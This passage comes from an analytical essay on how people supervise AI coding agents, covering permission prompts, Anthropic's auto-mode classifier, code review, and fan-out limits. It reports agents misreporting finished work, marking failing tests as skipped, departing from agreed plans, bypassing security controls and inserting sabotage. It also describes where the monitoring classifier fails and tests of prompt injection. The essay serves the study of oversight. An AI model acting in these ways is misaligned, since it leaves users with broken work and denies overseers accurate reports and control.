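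The interviews explain some of this. One practitioner said that manual approval "defeats the point of being faster", because it meant clicking something every 10 seconds. Another was quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that they "stopped caring". A third said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read anything. These are different problems. A better prompt might help someone who can't tell what a command does, but it won't give someone on a deadline more time to read it.

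People also skip prompts selectively. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. Several interviewees paid less attention inside a sandbox, which makes sense if the agent can't do much damage there. Skimming a request to run a test and reading a request to delete a folder would be a good use of limited attention. But users have to recognise which kind of request it is before they decide how closely to read it.

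In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of practitioners said they pay close attention to permissions. People may be less careful than this suggests, because the practitioners were describing themselves, and those who respond to a survey on permissions may care about them more than most.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often do so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to often approve at least one type without close review (61%). They may overestimate how much reading the code protects them, because a command can send out a password without leaving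 any trace in the code.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get more prompts. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it suggests that telling developers to be careful may not change much.

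### More auto-approval, more interruptions

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how users of Claude Code move from approving each action to interrupting the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic took this as a sign of *active monitoring*, in which experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when they need to.

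But users may also interrupt more because they get fewer prompts. Someone who has to approve every action can object by refusing one, but once they turn prompts off, they can object only by interrupting. If a user used to refuse an action in 4% of turns and now interrupts in an additional 4% of turns instead, they are objecting as often as before. Anthropic's figures count interruptions but not refusals, so they can't rule this out.

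The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. A model sorted half a million interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Someone who stops a hanging agent has noticed the delay but may not have read any of the trace. If interruptions to give context or corrections made up 32% of the total at every level of experience, they would have risen from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Anthropic didn't break the reasons down by experience, so the real change could be larger or smaller.

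Experienced users may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since people who dislike it probably leave long before their 750th session. Staff at Anthropic seem to have stepped in less as the agent got better. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom use more safeguards, as might be expected if they were replacing approval with another form of supervision. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in different kinds of work with their use of various safeguards, and none of the 110 comparisons showed a significant link. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Still, 57% of the developers said they watched the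 agent's output and intervened when necessary, so at least some active monitoring probably happens.

Outside Claude Code, people were less involved in the most complex work. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its business customers had built and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. We would expect this drop if permission prompts delay long runs, but complexity isn't the same as duration, and Anthropic couldn't link these actions into whole runs. Both figures may also be too high, because the model Anthropic used sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement.

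This evidence doesn't show that experienced users supervise less effectively, because they may be interrupting only when it matters. To find out, researchers would have to compare the share of harmful actions that users stop with prompts on and off, counting the harmful actions that nobody noticed.

### Leaving the decision to a classifier

Auto mode still checks actions before they run, but most decisions no longer go to a person. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise.

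The software first lets through actions that can't change anything and those that match a narrow allow rule. It ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since developers can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

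The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to influence the classifier's decision, and the tool results because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions.

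In early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite their history.

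When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and usually tries a safer approach. A mistaken block therefore tends to cause one retry rather than an hour's wait for someone to return. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a 40-action task has about a 15% chance of at least one mistaken block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the run if the agent is running without a screen to show the prompt. Someone who leaves can still come back to a stalled task, but probably much less often than with ordinary prompts.

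The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 such attacks on three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission prompts bypassed and no classifier, so the result is little help in judging how much protection the classifier adds.

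Anthropic has also said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. How much a user loses by switching depends on how well they were reviewing before. If they reviewed like the testers, the classifier would catch many more dangerous commands than they would, and it would keep catching them while the user was away.

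But the classifier looks for harmful or unauthorised actions, and many faults are neither. In the invoice repair, it might well stop the agent from sending four hundred unrequested invoices. The altered test, though, would go through unchecked because it is an edit inside the project folder. With manual approval, the developer would at least have seen the new total, if only briefly, before the agent saved it. In auto mode, they can catch the change only if they are watching at the time or when they review the finished work.

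## Reviewing the work after a long run

A developer who comes back to a finished run has to review all of it at once, whereas in a chat they would have reviewed each change before asking for the next. After the invoice repair, they have three edited files, a passing set of tests, a tidy summary and a trace of several dozen steps. The files don't show which alternatives the agent rejected.

A developer who checks the work at the end can take as long as they like, read in any order and run the program themselves, and they don't spend time on mistakes the agent has already fixed. But few people read everything, and the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often relied on summaries and passing tests instead. The agent writes the summaries and may be able to edit the tests, so neither is an independent check.

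### How much there is to read

Suppose an agent changes ten lines of code a minute and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. These assumed figures keep the arithmetic simple, but real rates vary a good deal with the code and the reviewer.

| Length of run | Lines changed | Time to read them all | Share read in half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 15 minutes | all |
| 25 minutes | 250 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 40% |
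| 2 hours | 1,200 | 6 hours | 8% |

On these figures, reading takes three times as long as the run, so 24 five-minute runs need as much reading as one two-hour run. But a developer can read the output of a five-minute run in one sitting, while they still remember what they asked for. Reading the output of a two-hour run would take six hours, which is most of a working day. A developer who spends half an hour on it gets through 100 lines, and if the fault is equally likely to be on any line, they have an 8% chance of reaching it. Reading twice as fast would raise that to 17%, if they still noticed as much. Starting with the riskiest parts would help more, but only if they know which parts those are.

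Parts of a large change can also affect each other. Five parts form 10 pairs, while 50 parts form 1,225. The parts in most pairs don't interact, but the reviewer has to work out which ones do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much code developers produced at a software company that was adopting AI tools. With the very largest changes capped, the average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed 26 hours a month to read one developer's output in 2025 and 63 hours in 2026. Some of those lines probably needed little reading, but it is hard to see how colleagues could have read all the rest carefully.

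Reviewers take the size of a change into account. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most trusted AI-written changes less at first. When judging these changes, they gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than to the usual cues about authorship. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agent-written changes that projects did not accept tended to be larger and touch more files. They also failed more automated checks, so agents may simply do worse on bigger jobs.

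An agent might search for hours and then change only two lines. The reviewer can read them in seconds but may have to retrace much of the search to know whether they are right.

### Failures that a finished result hides

Some failures are hard to see in the finished work, even for someone who reads it. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases in which the agent merely lacked the ability. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 kinds. At least four of these kinds can be present even when the result looks complete.

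| What the agent did | Share of reported failures | Example or description | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% | A user approved a plan, and the agent quietly did something else | Compare the plan with the changes |
| Reported work it had not done | 10.3% | An agent left one of 15 files unchanged but reported that it had updated it | Compare the summary with the files |
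| Worked outside the task | 7.5% | An agent changed things the user had not asked about | Read the full list of changes |
| Passed a check without doing the job | 1.9% | An agent that had to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped | Read the tests |

The shares describe complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail in these ways. Nobody posts about a failure they haven't noticed.

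Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios, each describing one kind of failure. Users tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). The serious, hidden failures included agents reporting work they had not done and agents bypassing security controls. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and users may have rated a failure as more serious partly because it was hidden.

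Only 4 of the 17 people who rated the last kind in the table said they had experienced it, while 13 of 16 said an agent had flattered them too much. Flattery is visible in every reply, but users may never notice that an agent skipped a test, so the low count is not very reassuring.

One participant routinely read the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. This would expose most false reports of finished work.

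### What people miss when the tests pass

A *silent defect* is a fault in finished work that triggers no error message or failed test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch such defects. Thirty-six participants, most with intermediate Python skills, each used a coding agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect, and one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem.

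Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but they were warned in the instructions that passing them did not guarantee a correct function. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They moved on when they were satisfied.

In one task, similar to the invoice repair, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the correct balance is then zero.

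Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how confident participants were in the solution and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each on a scale from 1 to 5.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what they did to check it, such as reading the code, reopening the instructions or running examples.
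- *Effective oversight* is whether they found the defect and fixed it.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. If a developer feels they checked something less carefully than usual, that feeling may therefore be worth acting on.

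Nearly everyone did some checking, as the researchers found when they traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| All cases | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| They checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| This produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

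Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path. In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant. Judged only by the number of checks they made, most of these participants would have seemed careful.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They spent some of the extra five minutes repairing and retesting the function rather than looking for faults. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

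After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, and their confidence hardly changed, but more of them recognised the defect. Feedback about missed defects may have helped, although participants also had more practice with the tasks by then.

Programming skill seems to have mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people may learn little about reviewing agents' work from using them regularly.

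### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure puts people on their guard, and that the effect fades quickly. If so, the user of a mostly reliable agent would seldom be on guard.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but participants did no better overall after a visible failure in the same round (40%) than before one (39%). By the second round, everyone had already seen a visible failure. The two subgroups also add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, not 40%, so one of the counts is probably off by one.

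The experiment did not vary how long the agent worked. Each run produced a single function for someone who was already at the screen, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about long runs. At 10.8 minutes per function, a run that delivered 20 functions would need 3.6 hours of attention. That estimate is probably too high, because the 10.8 minutes include prompting the agent and repairing faulty code.

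Detection in ordinary work could be worse than 39% if defects are rarer there. One task in three in the study had a silent defect, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Detection could also be better, because the participants had no stake in the code. One said the tasks "felt low stakes", so they saw no need to put in as much effort. A developer whose customers will receive the invoices has more reason to test a refund.

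### How people review agents' code at work

Developers usually review each other's work through *pull requests*, proposed changes that others can examine before someone merges them into the shared code. Records from GitHub, which hosts many software projects, show how long these reviews take and what reviewers write.

Many projects accept agents' pull requests quickly. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were accepted within six minutes, enough time to read 20 lines at the pace assumed above. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. But some merges are automatic, and a developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, so a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

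People take longer to reject an agent's work than to accept it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes intended to make software run faster. The median time was 1.2 hours for accepted changes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones, although some rejections came from a rule that closes inactive requests. Approving a change takes one click, but a reviewer who suspects a problem has to investigate it and perhaps explain it.

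Most accepted changes draw little discussion. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents (22%). In a larger sample of 33,596 from popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had visible human involvement.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's, so the low rate doesn't show that they neglect agents' work in particular. The clearest difference was in what reviewers wrote. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's work. Duma and colleagues point out that someone can read a change carefully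 without leaving a comment, so the records can't show how much people read.

Other studies found more discussion of agents' work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The averages may differ between studies because they cover different projects and agents, and because people may give agents different work from what they do themselves.

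*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Some of those other changes probably involved AI that left no trace. Wordier code would also lower the number of comments per line, even if reviewers paid as much attention to each change as before.

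### One company doubles its output

He et al. studied one company's internal records, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the volume of work, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

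| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review, and most of the additional work got a quick approval or no human review.

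Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision. Careful review therefore became rarer mainly as the volume of changes grew, not because reviewers cared less about changes they knew an AI had written. The company applied the labels itself, and developers chose when to use AI, so these comparisons don't establish causes.

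In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 82% had used AI to review code, commonly to understand a change or guide their own review. Fatigue doesn't affect an AI reviewer after 1,000 lines, but a human who relies on its account of a change is again reading a summary instead of the work.

### Would reversals reveal weak review?

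Developers can reverse a merged change that turns out to be harmful. If reviewers at He and colleagues' company had begun to let many badly broken changes through, reversals should have become more common. Instead, reversals fell slightly as a share of all pull requests while output doubled. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about silent defects.

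A change is reversed only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. In the invoice repair, the first sign of the fault might be a customer's complaint weeks later. By then, other code may depend on the repair, most of which was correct, so a developer would probably fix the faulty part and leave the rest in place.

The reversal rate might change little even if silent defects double. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers reverse ten of every 1,000 merged changes for obvious faults. Another 20 contain silent defects, and developers eventually reverse one in ten of those, for a total of 12 reversals, or 1.2%. If weaker review doubles the number of silent defects to 40, the reversal rate rises only to 1.4%. If agents also test their work more thoroughly and cut reversals for obvious faults from ten to eight, the rate returns to 1.2%, even though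 there are still twice as many silent defects as before.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the week after such a change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature. They were busier in general, and there was no clear sign of extra repairs. This test could catch faults that developers fixed without reversing the change, but it missed repairs by other developers and anything that surfaced after two weeks. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out undiscovered defects and can't rule out a loss of quality.

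If the share of changes with faults stays the same while output doubles, there will be more faults in total. A company could find out what its reviewers miss, including faults that nobody has noticed yet, by having independent experts closely examine a random sample of approved changes.

### Web tasks and research reports

Outside coding, reviewers often have no tests to rely on. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company each run three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. The agent was slow, and eight of the 12 said they would like to leave it working and come back to review the result. But they found the record of its work long and repetitive. One said that if they didn't check immediately, it was hard to go back.

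Participants and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of whether an aquarium's annual passes would save money. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. In the faulty pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

The researchers later tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. As in the coding experiment, a convincing account of the work raised people's confidence without meaningfully improving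 their accuracy.

A long research report poses a similar problem, because the reader can check it only by looking up its sources. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026), which analysed logs from Asta, an AI research assistant. One of Asta's tools takes about two minutes to write a report with citations. Users clicked through to a cited paper in only about 4% to 6% of those reports.

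This understates how much they checked, because readers can also open the supporting passage in a panel within the report. Users opened these passages 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first, so some apparently learned to check more. About half of the tool's users went back to earlier reports, typically hours later. But people also click on papers because they find them interesting, and the logs don't distinguish those clicks from checking.

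Even people told to judge accuracy rarely look at sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI chat systems. Rates of clicking on references, or hovering over them for a preview, stayed below 25% for every system, while satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The answers were short, with far less to check than a long report.

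Many researchers also fail to check references when no agent is involved. In the *GhostCite* (2026) survey, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. People who receive an agent's report with 40 citations may therefore never have had the habit of checking them.

Spot checks can help because a reader can usually check one citation without reading the rest. If four of a report's 40 citations don't support the claims attached to them, a reader who checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four, and a reader who checks ten has a 70% chance. Finding one is a good reason to distrust the report, but the reader may still miss the other three.

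## Supervising several agents at once

A developer who has handed off the 25-minute invoice repair could start a second agent on another bug and a third on the documentation, then check on each in turn. Longer runs make this easier because each agent needs attention less often. But every extra agent takes time the developer could have spent checking the others.

### Filling the wait

Waiting often prompts people to start another agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in their research organisation at Microsoft. The developers consistently said they ran agents in parallel to use time they would otherwise have spent waiting. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one said. Most ran two to four sessions at once, and eight of the 14 usually ran three. One had a cloud setup that could spread small, separate issues across 20 sessions.

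On average, the participants estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions in parallel, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. The parallel share is surely higher than among developers in general, because the researchers had asked for people with extensive experience of running parallel sessions.

Running several agents in parallel can use up all the free time that long runs create. One developer who ran five or six at a time was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, and said it was like "doing full-time coding again". The developers also failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which session was working on which feature, and had trouble resuming their work after an interruption.

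Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues noticed the same tendency in robotics two decades earlier. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), they observed that a more autonomous robot leaves its operator with free time, and that the trend was to use this time to operate more robots.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time* (NT), which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back up to that level. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the *fan-out* (FO), a term that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, connected to these times with an equation. In its usual form, it is

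FO = NT/IT + 1.

Each robot runs alone for NT minutes and then needs the person for IT minutes, so a full cycle lasts NT + IT minutes. Fan-out is the number of visits that fit into one cycle. If agents run for 30 minutes and each visit takes five, a cycle lasts 35 minutes and one person can supervise seven agents. If the person also needs five minutes to get reoriented at the start of each visit, visits take ten minutes, a cycle lasts 40, and the limit falls to four agents. The five minutes of reorientation are an assumption, and the real resumption lag may be shorter or longer.

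| Length of run | Length of visit | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 25 |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 13 |
| 2 hours | 20 minutes | 7 |

Longer runs raise the fan-out only if visits grow more slowly than runs. A two-hour run usually leaves more to check than a 30-minute one, and if the visit also takes four times as long, the user can still run only seven agents. At the rates assumed in the previous section, reading all of an agent's changes takes three times as long as the run. The fan-out is then 1/3 + 1, or about 1.3, however long the run lasts, so a user who reads everything can't keep two agents busy.

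A user who starts more agents than the formula allows has to let them wait or shorten the visits. With ten agents, 30-minute runs and five-minute visits, each round takes 50 minutes, so every agent works for 30 minutes, waits for 15 and then gets its visit. To eliminate the wait, the user would have to cut each visit to three minutes and 20 seconds.

Checking on agents during their runs would take still more time. With the invented figures used earlier for timing such checks, the best schedule was a two-minute check about every 15 minutes. For seven agents, those checks alone would take about 54 minutes of every hour.

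### Agents that finish at the same time

The formula also assumes that the agents take turns. In practice, two may finish within a minute of each other, and later all seven may be working while the user has nothing to do. Suppose the runs still average 30 minutes and the visits five, but both vary randomly, following the exponential distributions used in simple queueing models. Each of the seven agents would then wait an average of about eight minutes per cycle for the user. On average, about five agents would be working at any time, compared with six if they took turns.

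Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such delays to the formula. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) They distinguished three kinds of waiting time:

- *Interaction waiting time* (WTI) passes while the operator works out what is wrong with a drone and tells it what to do.
- *Queue waiting time* (WTQ) passes while the operator is busy with another drone.
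- *Waiting time from loss of situation awareness* (WTSA) passes when a drone needs attention and the operator hasn't realised it.

The first kind is already part of IT. They added up the other two to get WT, the total waiting time outside the interaction:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1, where WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA.

If an agent runs for 30 minutes between five-minute visits, the fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or seven. If the agent also waits five minutes in the queue and another five before the user notices it has stopped, the fan-out falls to 30/15 + 1, or three. Cummings and Mitchell meant this second calculation as a more cautious upper limit, rather than a prediction of how many machines someone could control.

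### Four drones and one operator

In their experiment, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, were in charge of four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

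Three operators used each of four kinds of software. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds in the queue. Operators left drones circling after forgetting to attack a target, or let them fly into dangerous areas. Both the unnoticed waits and the queues were significantly longer in the harder session.

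Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was not busy with anything else, so having too much to do at that moment can't fully explain the unnoticed waits. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and Schooler's study also missed many of their callouts when they had nothing else to do. But Cummings and Mitchell inferred what operators were doing from mouse clicks and time stamps, so an operator who was thinking about the problem may have looked inactive.

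Operators whose software warned them of busy periods became absorbed in rearranging the schedule and neglected what the drones were doing at the time. In the harder session, they overlooked waiting drones for significantly longer than operators whose software armed and fired automatically.

When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times, their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The most automated version had the smallest drop. They calculated these limits but didn't test them, since everyone supervised exactly four drones. The percentages are also rough because only three people used each version.

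They also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The original formula leaves the user no free time. In the example with 30-minute runs and five-minute visits, four agents would keep the user busy 57% of the time and five agents 71%, so a 70% limit would allow four agents instead of seven. With ten-minute visits, it would allow two instead of four.

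Beyond some point, adding machines can make the whole team less productive. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) reviewed earlier research and built a model in which each additional vehicle contributes less than the one before, until total productivity declines.

A drone waiting for human attention is often a bigger problem than a waiting coding agent. The drone can miss its target or drift into danger, while a coding agent that has stopped to ask which tax table applies only delays the work. A coding agent that has gone wrong but keeps working is more like the drone drifting into danger, because the damage can grow until someone notices.

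### What the formula leaves out

The fan-out formula estimates how many agents a user can keep working, so shorter visits always raise the result. Someone who cuts five-minute visits to one minute can run 31 agents on 30-minute tasks instead of seven. The calculation doesn't account for whether they examined anything in that minute. At the reading speed assumed earlier, even a five-minute visit only allows time to read about 6% of the changes from a 30-minute run.

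The original definitions are stricter than this. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, which may be long before the agent stops. In the invoice repair, it arguably ended when the agent changed the test to expect the wrong total. Interaction time should last until performance is acceptable again, so it should include finding and correcting that change. But a user can't see when performance drops, and will probably measure interaction time from when the agent stops to when it gets its next instruction. Measured this way, supervision looks efficient when the user carelessly replies "looks good, carry on", because the interaction is short.

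Operators also lose time to false alarms, when they turn to a robot that doesn't need help. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the model behind fan-out ignores these. An AI agent that asks an unnecessary question wastes its supervisor's time in the same way.

People who check on agents only briefly may also miss faults they could have seen. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Minimal code review accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. If people review this lightly, they are likely to miss more faults as they supervise more agents.

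### Agent hours at Anthropic

The most detailed figures on how a company's staff work with many agents come from Anthropic. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents had worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. They concluded that human attention now limited what the agents could produce. One employee described the work as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used as a headline. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains how the researchers calculated the main figures.

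| Result | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Six agent hours per employee hour | They added up the time that agents spent generating text and using tools in interactive sessions, including helper agents, and left out waits of over 30 minutes. They counted 40 hours a week per employee. |
| About 80% of interactive session time spent waiting for a person | They compared the time spent waiting for human input with the total session time. |
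| Half a work week for non-technical staff to read all their agents' output | They converted the output to words at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that a model produces) and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. |
| Meta-work up from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions | An automated classifier judged a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. |

The six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that a typical employee supervises six agents. One session that splits its work among five helper agents can add five agent hours in an hour, although the employee may deal with only one of them. Heavy users also raise the average, and the ratio in the research organisation was 19 to one. But the ratio excludes fully autonomous agents, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes, so the company's agents did more work in total than the ratio reflects.

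At six agent hours per employee hour, an employee working a 40-hour week would have 240 agent hours. A week has only 168 hours, so some agents would have to run at the same time even if they worked day and night. Johnston and colleagues report a much lower median for OpenAI employees, 2.5 hours in a day, but heavy users can raise an average well above the median.

### Do nights and breaks count as waiting?

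The 80% is harder to interpret because it isn't clear whether it leaves out long breaks, which the count of agent hours does. If it includes them, a session left open overnight can add 14 hours of waiting, even though nobody would expect an answer during the night.

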